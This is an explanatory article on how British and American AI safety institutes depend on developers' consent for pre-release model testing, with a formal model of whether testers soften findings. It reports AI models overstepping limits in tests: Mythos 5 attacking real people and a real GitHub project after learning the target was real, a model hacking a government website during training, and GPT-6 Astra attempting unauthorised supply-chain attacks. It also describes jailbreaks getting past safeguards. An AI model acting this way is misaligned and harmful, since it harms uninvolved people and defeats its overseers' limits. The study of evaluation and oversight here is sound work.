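# How AI safety institutes depend on developers for access to unreleased models

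## The government institutes and the access they depend on

On 1 September 2026 the American company Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, an AI model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, to approved US organisations. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests such models for dangerous abilities, had not received it beforehand, and no UK law entitled AISI to the model. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) called this the first time the company had bypassed the institute before a release.

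AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that train these models, called developers, decide whether either institute gets access to one before its public release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI cannot compel a company to share a model and relies on developers' goodwill, and that changing this would require legislation.

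### Two testers without powers

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set up AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it took its present name in February 2025. It belonged to the science and technology department until July 2026, when a reorganisation moved it to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that in the spring of 2026 it had roughly 100 staff, drawn from the intelligence agencies, academia and technology companies, and £360 million in government funding. Mint's *AI oversight*, a September 2026 column, put its annual budget at about £66 million. In October the government promised another £120 million, as AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported.

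CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. It has changed its name twice, most recently in autumn 2026 to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI); "CAISI" below refers to the body under all three names. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget. Congress had given it the same sum in each of the two previous fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman behind a bill to write CAISI into law, told a House hearing in July 2026 that it needs closer to $100 million, though his own bill provides $20 million.

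The difference in funding affects how many tests each institute can build and how many people it can hire to run them, but their legal positions are much the same. Neither is a regulator, and neither can block or delay a release, fine a company that declines to cooperate, or order a developer to submit a model.

The Associated Press compares CAISI with the US road safety regulator, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and prescribes national standards. That regulator can also buy the cars it tests from an ordinary dealer. An AI tester lacks the regulator's authority and cannot buy a model that is not yet on sale, so it has to get access from the developer.

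By 2024, British ministers planned to put AISI on a statutory footing, according to *Our First Year* by Ilott and Leung, the institute's director and chief technology officer, who called this a critical step towards the power and independence it required. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in the country's safeguards. The committee notes that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor any action when the government and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. It would keep AISI as a technical body and give the enforcement powers to a separate regulator, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Meanwhile, in October 2026, ministers tabled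 a clause that would let the government inspect AI companies and test their systems wherever they are, according to Smith (2026) in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. The clause was still a proposal at that point, and AISI's access still depended on agreement with developers.

### What an evaluation measures

An evaluation is a structured attempt to find out what a model can do and how it behaves. Ilott and Leung describe three methods. Automated benchmarks test a model on hundreds of questions to gauge its abilities quickly. In red-teaming, specialists in a particular threat probe the model at length, much as an attacker would. In human uplift studies, which resemble clinical trials, researchers give some participants, such as novices or computer science students, access to an AI system and measure whether it makes them better at a potentially harmful task.

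AISI tests models for the risks that governments worry about most. It examines whether a model can help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, whether it can act autonomously over long tasks, and whether its safeguards (the training and filters that make it refuse dangerous requests) withstand attempts to bypass them. It has also studied effects on society.

One of AISI's cyber tests simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI thinks would take human experts about 20 hours. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reported in May 2026 that a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts. AISI also tests models' safeguards. The New York Times watched its red team ask a chatbot for instructions for making anthrax. The chatbot refused, but after the team sent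 it thousands of automated prompts, it eventually supplied a recipe. The team reports such weaknesses to the developer, which tries to fix them.

Results like these depend heavily on which version of a model the developer supplies and how much computation the test allows. An earlier version of the same Mythos model that Anthropic supplied completed the 32-step attack in only three of ten attempts. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) per attempt, and the newest models' progress rose steeply after the first million. A tester who stopped at one million would have reported a much weaker attacker without making an error in the ordinary sense, and a reader who saw only the score could not have known that a longer test would have given a different result.

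An evaluation can show that a model is able to do something, but when it finds no such ability, the tester may only have not tried hard enough. This is one reason Ilott and Leung insist that their tests are not "government safety certificates" and that AISI never endorses a model as safe.

### Why the timing matters

Before release, a developer can still retrain the model, strengthen its filters, limit who may use it or hold it back. Governments can use that time to warn hospitals and banks. After release, people are already exposed to any danger that testing finds. With open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, there may be no remedy, since nobody can reliably recall the copies.

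Timing also affects who can check an institute's findings. Once a model is on general sale, universities and rival companies can run their own tests, and an institute that understated a danger would risk an embarrassing correction. Before release, very few outsiders have access to the model. When Anthropic announced the original Mythos in April 2026, AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it, according to the New York Times. Other experts cited AISI's findings widely, but hardly any of them could have repeated the work.

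AISI can partly avoid depending on developers by testing models after their public release, as it regularly does. But this only works if there is a public release. Anthropic distributes Mythos 5.1 through what it calls trusted access programmes, so AISI had no public version to test instead. For such a model, the developer's consent matters as much after launch as before.

### What each level of access lets a tester find

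"Access" covers many arrangements, so a developer can truthfully say it gave a tester access while withholding most of what the tester needs.

The most basic form of access lets testers type requests and read the answers, as a customer would. This is the right way to find out whether safeguards work, because an attacker would face the same ones, but it is a poor way to measure what the model can do. If the model refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen, the tester still does not know whether it could have given a competent answer. Testers can get past refusals, but doing so takes time. AISI's red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot.

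A reduced-safeguard model, with its refusals or filters weakened or removed, lets testers measure what the model would offer somebody who had defeated its protections. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes AISI's test of such a version of Mythos 5. AISI switched off the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models, left internet access on, and asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. If the safeguards had been on, the filters might well have interrupted the exercise, and AISI would then have learned about the filters but little about how the model behaves without them.

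Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and developers often show customers only a summary of it. The full text can help a tester work out why a model did something, for instance whether it had noticed that it was being tested, or had recognised that an action was out of bounds and gone ahead. The written reasoning may not match the computation that produced the answer, so it is imperfect evidence, but final answers alone can be badly misleading. Sayash Kapoor, who researches how to evaluate AI agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. The agent may make the correct booking but commit a serious mistake on the way, which only someone who examines all of its steps will notice.

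The weights are the numerical parameters that training produces. A tester that has them can run the model on its own machines, train it to stop refusing requests without asking the developer for a special version, and examine its internal activity for signs of something that does not appear in its output. Having the weights also makes the tester more independent. A developer that hosts the model can generally see what the tester asks and can switch the model off, but it can do neither when the tester runs its own copy. For the same reason, anyone can test an open-weight model without permission. Developers of closed models have reason to refuse to share the weights, which are their most valuable secret.

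Training records can answer questions that testing the finished model cannot. They can show whether something went wrong during development and whether the model had already seen the test questions, in which case a high score means little. AFP mentions an OpenAI model that bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website. A tester who questioned a later version of that model might never have learned of this.

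A developer's staff can also tell an evaluator which versions of a model exist, how the company uses them internally and which results they found worrying. Australia's parliamentary committee on AI has proposed evaluators who work inside developers with "employee-like access" to systems and activities, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Such evaluators could find out what to ask for, while outside testers often cannot and may never know that a stronger version of the model was available.

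The deeper the access a tester needs, the more the tester relies on the developer. Anyone with an account can query a public model, but a tester can use a version without safeguards or talk to the engineers who trained it only if the developer is willing to help. Testers are most likely to find something the public could not when they have this deeper access.

### What dependence on consent might change

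A tester is access-dependent when its future work requires the continuing consent of the developers it tests. AISI evaluated 16 models in its first year, and it needs a developer's cooperation again for each new model. Instead of suppressing a report it disliked, a company could be slower to provide access to its next model.

Access may require more than the developer's consent. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to hold new models back from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them, which interrupted access for 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said afterwards that with someone else's technology "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as quoted in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (The Indian Express).

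Depending on developers' consent might change what the institutes test, what they find, how they describe it, or what they publish. An institute might accept a model with its filters on when it should have insisted on one without them, or give up on an attack after a million tokens. It might describe six successes in ten as "some success", or hold back a report until after the launch. Any of these would be softening if the institute did it to make matters easier for the developer than the evidence warranted.

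Each of them could also have an innocent explanation. Computation costs money, cautious scientists hedge their claims, and Ilott and Leung say that AISI cannot publish all its results because they often contain sensitive material. A gap in the published findings is therefore weak evidence of deference to developers.

Losing access is also different from softening findings. AISI had no findings on Mythos 5.1 to soften, and outsiders could see that it had none, although Anthropic had not confirmed a reason when ITPro published *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. A softened report would be much harder to spot, because the public would have no obvious cause to doubt it. Identifying it would require comparing it with the report that the same staff would have written, on the same evidence, if the developer could not refuse them the next model. Nobody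 can observe that second report, so any evidence for softening has to be indirect.

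## What a voluntary access agreement gives each side

A test of an unreleased model begins with an agreement between a government and a developer. The developer then has to tell the institute that a model is coming and give it access. The institute tests the model and reports back to the developer, which decides whether to change anything. The public may or may not hear about the test. In late 2024, AISI and CAISI jointly tested two models this way, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both models are now outdated, but the reports on them are still a good guide to who decides what.

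### From the agreement to the model

CAISI announced its first agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic, which committed to share models before and after release. A month later, *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) pointed out that the full text was not public. The press release named no means of enforcement and no consequence for a company that disregarded a test result, and it did not define what kind of finding would call for action.

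In May 2026, CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST said that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. Some tests may therefore keep the safeguards on, and NIST did not explain who decides. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, and evaluators from across government can take part. NIST listed "driving voluntary product improvements" among the agreements' purposes, which suggests that a developer may leave a fault unfixed. NIST had also renegotiated the two older agreements, but the Romanian news agency Mediafax noted in *SUA vor testa modelele AI înainte de lansare* that officials did not disclose what had changed or which models CAISI had tested.

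A developer that refuses to sign breaks no law, and the institute can only wait for the public version. Refusing has become more conspicuous, though, because by May 2026 every major US frontier developer was taking part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

Signing an access agreement does not guarantee that the institute will get to test a particular model. The developer still has to tell the institute about the model early enough for staff to prepare, and outsiders do not know whether any agreement sets a minimum notice period. A developer that does not share a model faces no obvious penalty. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without sending it to AISI, a Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", and added that it had tested OpenAI's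 GPT-6 Astra the week before. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that AISI would not get new models from either company.

The developer also chooses which version to hand over. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that the version the institutes received had faults in calling software tools and formatting output. Staff adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors, but they warned that a version better suited to tool use might score higher. They made no claims about other versions of o1, so their findings may not have held for the one that customers got. This doesn't suggest that OpenAI chose a poor version on purpose, since models often have faults shortly before launch. An institute that dislikes what it receives can ask for something better or decline to run the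 test, but if it declines, it has no result and the developer can still launch on schedule.

At other times OpenAI has been much more forthcoming. From May 2025 AISI tried to break the company's safeguards against biological misuse, in a collaboration not tied to any one launch. OpenAI gave the institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguard systems, "helpful-only" models with certain guardrails removed, and its internal policy guidance on biological misuse. It also let testers read the reasoning of the internal models that monitor for dangerous requests, to help them find weaknesses faster. Its staff did custom technical work to make the access possible. The two sides met roughly weekly, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a third-party summary of the company's account. AISI could hardly have obtained any of this without OpenAI's cooperation.

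### The joint tests of 2024

Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI released o1 on 5 December. The institutes described their access to Sonnet as "a limited period" in their summary of the test, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, and used the same phrase in their o1 summary. They did not say how many days they had in either summary.

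The technical report on Sonnet, which the institutes published under their earlier names, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), gives a clearer account of how they used their access time. Staff first ran their tests on a practice set of tasks and read through the results by hand, looking for problems that might have limited the model's performance. They corrected their prompts and test environments before running the full set. With o1, some problems remained even after the full run, so they made more corrections and ran everything again. Each round uses up access time, so a short window limits how much of a model's ability testers can bring out, however candid they are about what they find.

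The institutes ran separate tests and compared their findings. They tested Sonnet on biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and safeguards. They tested o1 in the same areas except safeguards, perhaps because their version lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned for the public release. They compared each model with several that were already available.

| Test | New Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
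|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI: 40 public cyber challenges solved | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| AISI: "apprentice"-level cyber tasks solved | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% | 46% |
| CAISI: improvement of a machine-learning model, where 100% is the best human result | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| AISI: software engineering tasks solved | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| AISI: general reasoning tasks solved | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

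There are two figures for o1 because the institutes' documents differ. The summary gives 36%, while the technical report on o1, also by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), gives 46%, level with the best comparison model. One of the two looks like a mistake. o1's low score in software engineering is harder to interpret, because the faults in tool use might explain part of it.

CAISI tested Sonnet on a public set of multiple-choice biology research questions, and the model mostly scored well below human experts. With bioinformatics tools, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. AISI also tested biology but withheld its findings for both models "at this time", without giving a reason in the summaries.

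The safeguard tests probably produced the result Anthropic liked least. CAISI tried publicly available jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse, and in most cases they worked. AISI used both public and private jailbreaks and found that attackers could routinely get past the protections. Both institutes said this matched earlier research on other AI systems.

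The institutes warned readers not to take the results as an indication that either model was safe or appropriate for release. The findings were preliminary and covered only a few domains. The institutes had spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so the scores might understate what the models could do, and real users would probably discover techniques that the testers had not. Most of these warnings imply that a model could be more dangerous than its scores suggest, which is not what a tester would emphasize to please a developer.

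Both institutes planned longer tests of Sonnet after its release, "as enabled by their agreements with leading AI companies". So they expected more thorough testing to depend on what the developers had agreed to, even for a model already on public sale.

### What happens to the results

The institutes gave Anthropic and OpenAI their initial findings before each release. They did not report in either summary whether the company changed anything as a result.

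The arrangement worked well in a later case. CAISI found that an attacker could take remote control of an OpenAI agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites, and its trial attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the faults within one business day, according to the same third-party summary of OpenAI's account. A company has good reason to repair a flaw that threatens its customers and is easy to fix, but less reason to retrain a model or postpone a launch. If it refuses to do either, an institute can only warn ministers and other agencies and perhaps publish its findings.

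It is not public whether the developers in either of the 2024 tests saw a draft before publication, or what they were allowed to do with it. Showing the company a draft is useful because it can catch factual errors and point out details that would help an attacker. But the company can also argue about wording. How much that matters depends on who has final say over the text and whether the company has a deadline for comments.

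The companies' announcements, though not the findings, show one small sign of coordinated wording. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* and OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) introduce the government tests with the same words: "As part of our continued effort to partner with external experts". The companies are unlikely to have chosen these words independently. The institutes may have supplied or approved a sentence, or somebody at OpenAI may have copied Anthropic's.

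OpenAI mentioned the tests in its system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) but did not include the results. The institutes published their o1 results 13 days after the model came out, and their Sonnet results 28 days after that model's release. In the meantime, each company could cite a government test whose results the public could not yet read.

Institutes may well stay silent about a test more often than they report on it. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased, and officials had not named the models. If a developer shelves a model after such a test, there is also no release to prompt a report.

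AISI's tests had changed considerably by 2026. In one, AISI told AI agents to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems that were off limits. As in its test of Mythos 5, AISI switched off the cyber filters and allowed internet access. The test went wrong, and OpenAI later published its own account, which attributed two of the 19 resulting incidents to its model GPT-5.6 Sol and the others to another developer's models. In 2024, by contrast, the public had learned the conditions of the tests from the institutes.

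Socket, a software security company, reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026, and that this time OpenAI's launch material included an AISI evaluation. On 28 September, AISI published a post reporting that in simulations Astra made unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which compromise software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Readers could thus learn of an unflattering result from the tester much closer to launch than readers of the o1 system card could.

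Developers and testers sometimes publish together. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that on 23 October 2026 AISI and Anthropic each released an analysis of the July test in which Mythos 5 had attacked a real target. They must have agreed on the date, or at least known each other's plans. Both analyses were critical of the model. AISI found that it often carried on after learning that its target was a real person with no part in the test. Anthropic replayed the episode from one point in the transcript, and Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83% of runs, against 0–13% for three other models.

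Of the unpublished terms, those on publication and termination matter most to whether an institute softens its findings. If a developer can veto a report, an institute's silence might be the developer's decision, though the public would probably blame the institute. If the developer can end the agreement overnight, staff who are about to publish something unwelcome would risk losing access to the next model, whereas a year's notice would give them some protection. Nobody outside can tell which terms apply. The British government has published its general memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI in full, but they contain no terms on review, publication or the withdrawal of a model from testing. Both are "without prejudice to any binding agreements", so separate contracts covering these points may exist.

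### What developers gain and what they risk

A developer that cooperates gets help from experts it does not have to hire. In the o1 test, specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped CAISI with the part on cyberattacks, and specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the part on biology. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said that CAISI's technical, scientific and national security expertise complements the company's own testing, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*.

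A company can recruit virologists and hackers, but hiring does not give it access to secret intelligence about what a hostile state is trying to build. Testers in a classified setting can check a model against that intelligence and tell the developer that the model has a problem, even if they cannot explain exactly why. How much they tell developers is not public.

Cooperation also gives developers credibility, because customers, journalists and legislators who haven't read the institutes' disclaimers can mistake a system card's mention of government testing for an endorsement.

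A voluntary scheme that seems to work gives legislators a reason not to impose a compulsory one. Tom's Hardware noted that reports appeared the day before CAISI announced its May 2026 agreements that the Trump administration was considering a mandatory review of models before release. The timing is weak evidence that the companies signed to head this off, since agreements of this kind take more than a day to negotiate. But any company that would rather avoid a legal duty has an interest in keeping the voluntary tests going and being seen to do so, which gives the institutes some leverage despite their lack of powers.

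The first drawback of an access agreement is the time it takes. Haven quotes Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying in 2024 that testing before deployment was "a nice idea, but very difficult to implement". She expected regular dialogue between tester and developer to make the tests more thorough but to take more time and money on both sides. For a company racing its rivals to launch, a two-week delay may cost more than the staff time.

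Leaks are another worry for developers. OpenAI described in Astra's system card how it encrypted saved copies of the model and isolated its internal systems more strictly, after finding that Astra could discover and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A company that takes such precautions with its own staff will be cautious about giving an outside body a version with the filters off. The July incident must have added to this worry. On 1 October, UK AISI published an update on security changes to its tests and the work that remained.

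The findings may also embarrass the company. After the Sonnet report, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, which found "significant shortcomings" in the results on biology and safeguards. Jailbreaks worked on other companies' models too, but the criticism was about Anthropic because it had submitted its model for testing. A developer that stays out of such tests avoids this kind of publicity, at least until somebody tests its public version.

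### What else governments receive from the same companies

For a government, the main benefit of access is learning about a model early. Within days of Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026, AISI had tested the model and published an assessment. POLITICO asked eight national cybersecurity agencies elsewhere in Europe about the model. Only Germany's had opened talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*.

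But Britain also wants other things from these companies. On 14 February 2025 the science department (DSIT), then AISI's parent, announced the institute's new name and an agreement with Anthropic in the same press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The agreement, the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), is mostly about public services and economic growth. The two sides would explore how AI could improve citizens' access to government information, how British start-ups and universities could use Anthropic's systems, and how the government could use the company's data on how people use its models. One paragraph covers AISI, providing for continued joint research on capabilities and security risks.

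The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) followed in July and went further on commercial matters. It covers the use of OpenAI's models across government, possibly including justice, defence and education, and the company's possible role in AI Growth Zones, areas ministers have picked for data centres and related investment. AISI appears under "technical information exchange", where the two sides "may" set up a new programme to share technical information.

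Neither memorandum is legally binding, and both leave future procurement decisions open. Anthropic was later chosen to help build and pilot an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, starting with help for job seekers. The company said the project built on its memorandum. The work made the department responsible for AISI a customer of a company that AISI tested, but this does not show that anybody traded a contract for access to models.

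The sums grew with the autumn 2026 Budget, when the government announced a new AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money. OpenAI promised the lab another £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic promised up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support, according to the government text reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. Credits let the holder use a company's models without paying. Each company sets the price of its own models, so its pledge probably costs it less than the face value. Even so, the two pledges total up to £200 million, about three times AISI's reported annual budget.

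None of these credits go to AISI. The lab is to be an independent non-profit organisation, and techUK's *Budget Bytes* lists AISI's extra £120 million in the same package, which the trade association had lobbied for, as government money. Any pressure on the testers would therefore come indirectly, through ministers. If AISI wanted to publish a damaging report and the developer objected, the ministers who would have to back the institute would also be counting on that developer for half of the lab's credits and for trusted access to the models on which the lab is meant to run. They might also know people at the developer. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) reports that Matt Clifford, Anthropic's head of international affairs, who welcomed the new lab on the company's behalf, used to be the Prime Minister's AI adviser.

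## How the need for access could soften a tester's findings

Even an honest and well-funded tester could write a milder report than its evidence supports because it depends on the developer for access. The argument for this has four steps: a critical finding harms the developer, the developer can reduce or end the tester's access, the tester foresees this, and the tester adjusts its work to protect its access. All four steps are plausible, but the evidence for them is uneven, and the argument fails if any one of them is false.

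*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found that developers' own reporting is weak in areas where negative results could harm their reputation or attract regulation. One interviewee said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The study looked at what companies publish about themselves, but a company reluctant to produce negative results about its own models is unlikely to welcome them from a government.

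Most of the evidence for the second step comes from academics and other independent researchers. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, examined six developers and found that control over access lets them favour less commercially threatening research. Developers may also suspend the accounts of researchers who probe their models, and few offer a proper appeal. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites earlier work that found companies "implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers" who demonstrate safety flaws. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection for such work.

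A company can close an academic's account without anyone noticing, but a ban on a government institute would be hard to hide. The company could instead retaliate in milder ways, such as giving the institute less time to test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside assessors rarely get more than a few weeks with a model and often get only days. If a developer cut an institute's time from fifteen days to five, outsiders could not tell whether it was retaliating or rushing to launch.

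The evidence for the last two steps is little more than informed opinion. Brundage and colleagues write that because future access depends on good relations with developers, assessors "may face implicit pressure" to avoid findings that could jeopardise it, and that fear of a media backlash could lead them to soften critical conclusions. Several of the paper's more than 40 authors have direct experience of this position, since they work for METR and Apollo Research, non-profits that test models at developers' invitation. But Brundage and colleagues describe only a possibility and give no example of an assessor who softened a conclusion.

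An institute could soften its findings even if no developer has threatened it. The pressure depends on how likely the institute thinks a reprisal is, and it can be wrong about that. A developer might be willing to accept a harsh report, but an institute that always softens its reports will never find out. Losing access may not show the institute how a developer reacts to criticism either, because access can stop for reasons unrelated to its reports, as AISI's did for 17 days at the White House's request.

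### Five places where a tester can adjust

First, a tester who wants to avoid a quarrel can leave out the test most likely to go badly, and readers will not notice the omission. Developers' preferences may already influence what outsiders examine. Harrington and Vermeulen found that developers mostly involve outside researchers before release when the work fits the company's risk priorities. Brundage and colleagues write that assessors given non-public information concentrate on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks and on deception by models. They knew of no explicit outside assessment of a developer's safety culture. However, governments worry about the same weapons and attacks, so this pattern does not show that assessors were deferring to developers.

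A tester also has to decide how bad a result must be before it counts as a finding. The criteria for passing or failing a model are often implicit, as Brundage and colleagues note, and organisations differ on what makes a capability dangerous. An early version of Mythos, for example, completed AISI's 32-step attack in three of ten attempts. That is a finding if any success counts, but not if the model must succeed in most attempts. Either threshold is defensible if the tester sets it in advance, but a tester that sets it after seeing the score knows which one the developer would prefer.

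A tester can soften a result without changing any numbers, for example by describing six successes in ten attempts as "some success". Printing the figure next to the description limits this effect, because readers can then judge whether the description is fair.

A tester can soften the effect of a finding without changing the text by publishing it after the launch publicity has passed. The access agreement may also cause delay. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), on evaluators who work inside developers, warns that overly restrictive rules on notification and review could hold up disclosures or discourage evaluators from raising concerns. Outsiders can't tell whether the contract imposed a delay or the tester chose it.

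Finally, the tester can decide not to publish. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators with employee-like privileges. Two months later, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) reported that tensions over publishing findings were threatening the evaluators' independence.

Softening is harder to detect when it happens earlier in a tester's work. Someone with the underlying data could catch a misleading sentence in the report, but the data would contain no record of a test the tester never ran.

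### A small model of the choice

A tester's temptation to soften a report depends on what the tester gives up by softening it and how much future access that protects. The model below, created for this reference as an illustration, defines this trade-off precisely. Nobody has estimated its numbers for a real institute.

Suppose a developer releases one model after another, and the institute finds something unwelcome in each. A candid report is worth *B* to the public, and a softened one is worth a smaller amount, *b*. The developer ends access with probability *q* after a candid report, but never after a softened one. The institute values each release at a fraction *d* of the one before it. Once access ends, the institute produces nothing more of value.

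An institute that always softens its reports produces *b* + *db* + *d*²*b* + …, which adds up to

S = *b* / (1 − *d*).

An institute that is always candid produces *B* now. With probability 1 − *q* it still has access at the next release, where it faces the same prospects again, discounted by *d*. Its total, C, is therefore *B* + *d*(1 − *q*)C, and solving for C gives

C = *B* / (1 − *d*(1 − *q*)).

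Candour pays when C is at least as large as S. Rearranging that condition gives

*B*/*b* ≥ 1 + *dq*/(1 − *d*).

The right-hand side is the threshold for how many times more valuable a candid report must be than a softened one to justify the risk. The threshold is the same for an institute considering a single candid report before going back to softened ones.

| Weight on the next release (*d*) | *q* = 0.2 | *q* = 0.02 | Developer cannot withdraw access (*q* = 0) |
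|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.02 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 2.8 | 1.18 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 4.8 | 1.38 | 1 |

Suppose *d* = 0.9, a candid report is worth 20 and a softened one is worth 10. Always softening produces a total of 100. If each candid report carries a one-in-five risk of losing access, always being candid produces only about 71, so an institute that wants to do the most good will soften. If the risk is one in fifty, always being candid produces about 169, well above the 100 from softening. The evidence, the staff and their motives are the same in both cases.

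The table also shows that the threshold rises with *d*. An institute that is determined to test the most dangerous models of the coming decade has much more to lose by offending a developer than one that expects to close next year. Concern for the future, though usually desirable in a public body, therefore makes softening more attractive.

Access is less worth protecting if it might end anyway. If there is also a one-in-ten chance at each release that access will end whatever the institute writes, the threshold for *d* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.2 falls from 2.8 to about 1.85. The threshold would instead fall from 2.8 to 1.9 if an institute that lost early access could still test the public version, and if that work was worth half as much as a softened report before release.

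The model leaves a lot out. Many releases contain nothing embarrassing, and a developer may respond to criticism by cutting the testing time instead of ending access. An institute that softens a report could also lose its reputation once somebody else finds what it played down. The experience of stock analysts, rating agencies and pollution auditors has some bearing on how large *q* is in practice, or how large testers believe it to be.

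### When saying less serves the public

An institute can have good reasons to leave a finding out of a public report that have nothing to do with keeping its access. Suppose testers find a flaw and tell the developer privately, and the developer fixes it before release. The public is then safe from that flaw whether or not the report mentions it, so leaving it out does little harm. If publishing the finding would also teach attackers a technique that works on other companies' models, the public may be better off without it, and the institute should leave it out even if nobody could take its access away.

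Something close to this happened when OpenAI repaired its agent within one business day of CAISI's warning. Publishing CAISI's finding before the repair would have put users at risk, and afterwards there was less to warn them about. Publishing still had some value because other companies could check their own agents for the same fault.

Close contact between officials and companies makes such repairs possible. Reiss (2014) argues that calling a close relationship "capture" condemns it from the start and hides its potential benefits, and that much of the literature on capture is in tension with research that encourages regulators and industry to collaborate. A tester who published every flaw without first telling the developer would be very independent but would do little to help the people exposed to those flaws.

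For other findings, a private warning is a poor substitute for a candid report. If a model can help a novice make a pathogen and the developer releases it anyway, the warning has changed nothing, and health agencies, legislators and business customers need to know about the risk to make their own decisions. This makes *b* far smaller than *B*. In fact, *b* may even be negative, because a softened report from a government body can reassure people who would otherwise have been careful. If *b* is negative, candour is better at any value of *q*.

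The difficult cases lie between these two. Suppose a candid report is worth twice as much as a softened one, *d* is 0.9, and the institute puts *q* at 0.2. If those numbers were right, then according to the model the public would get more out of the institute over the years if it softened its reports. But the public would be relying on reports that the institute had secretly chosen to understate. The institute would also have made the estimates itself, and it has a strong incentive to believe that raising a problem privately is nearly as good as reporting it publicly.

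When an institute withholds the details of an attack, it should ask whether it would have done the same if its access to models were not at stake. If so, it is exercising ordinary discretion. If it would have published them, its need for access has changed what the public gets to read, even if the institute can defend withholding the details in exchange for access.

### Why a developer might not carry out the threat

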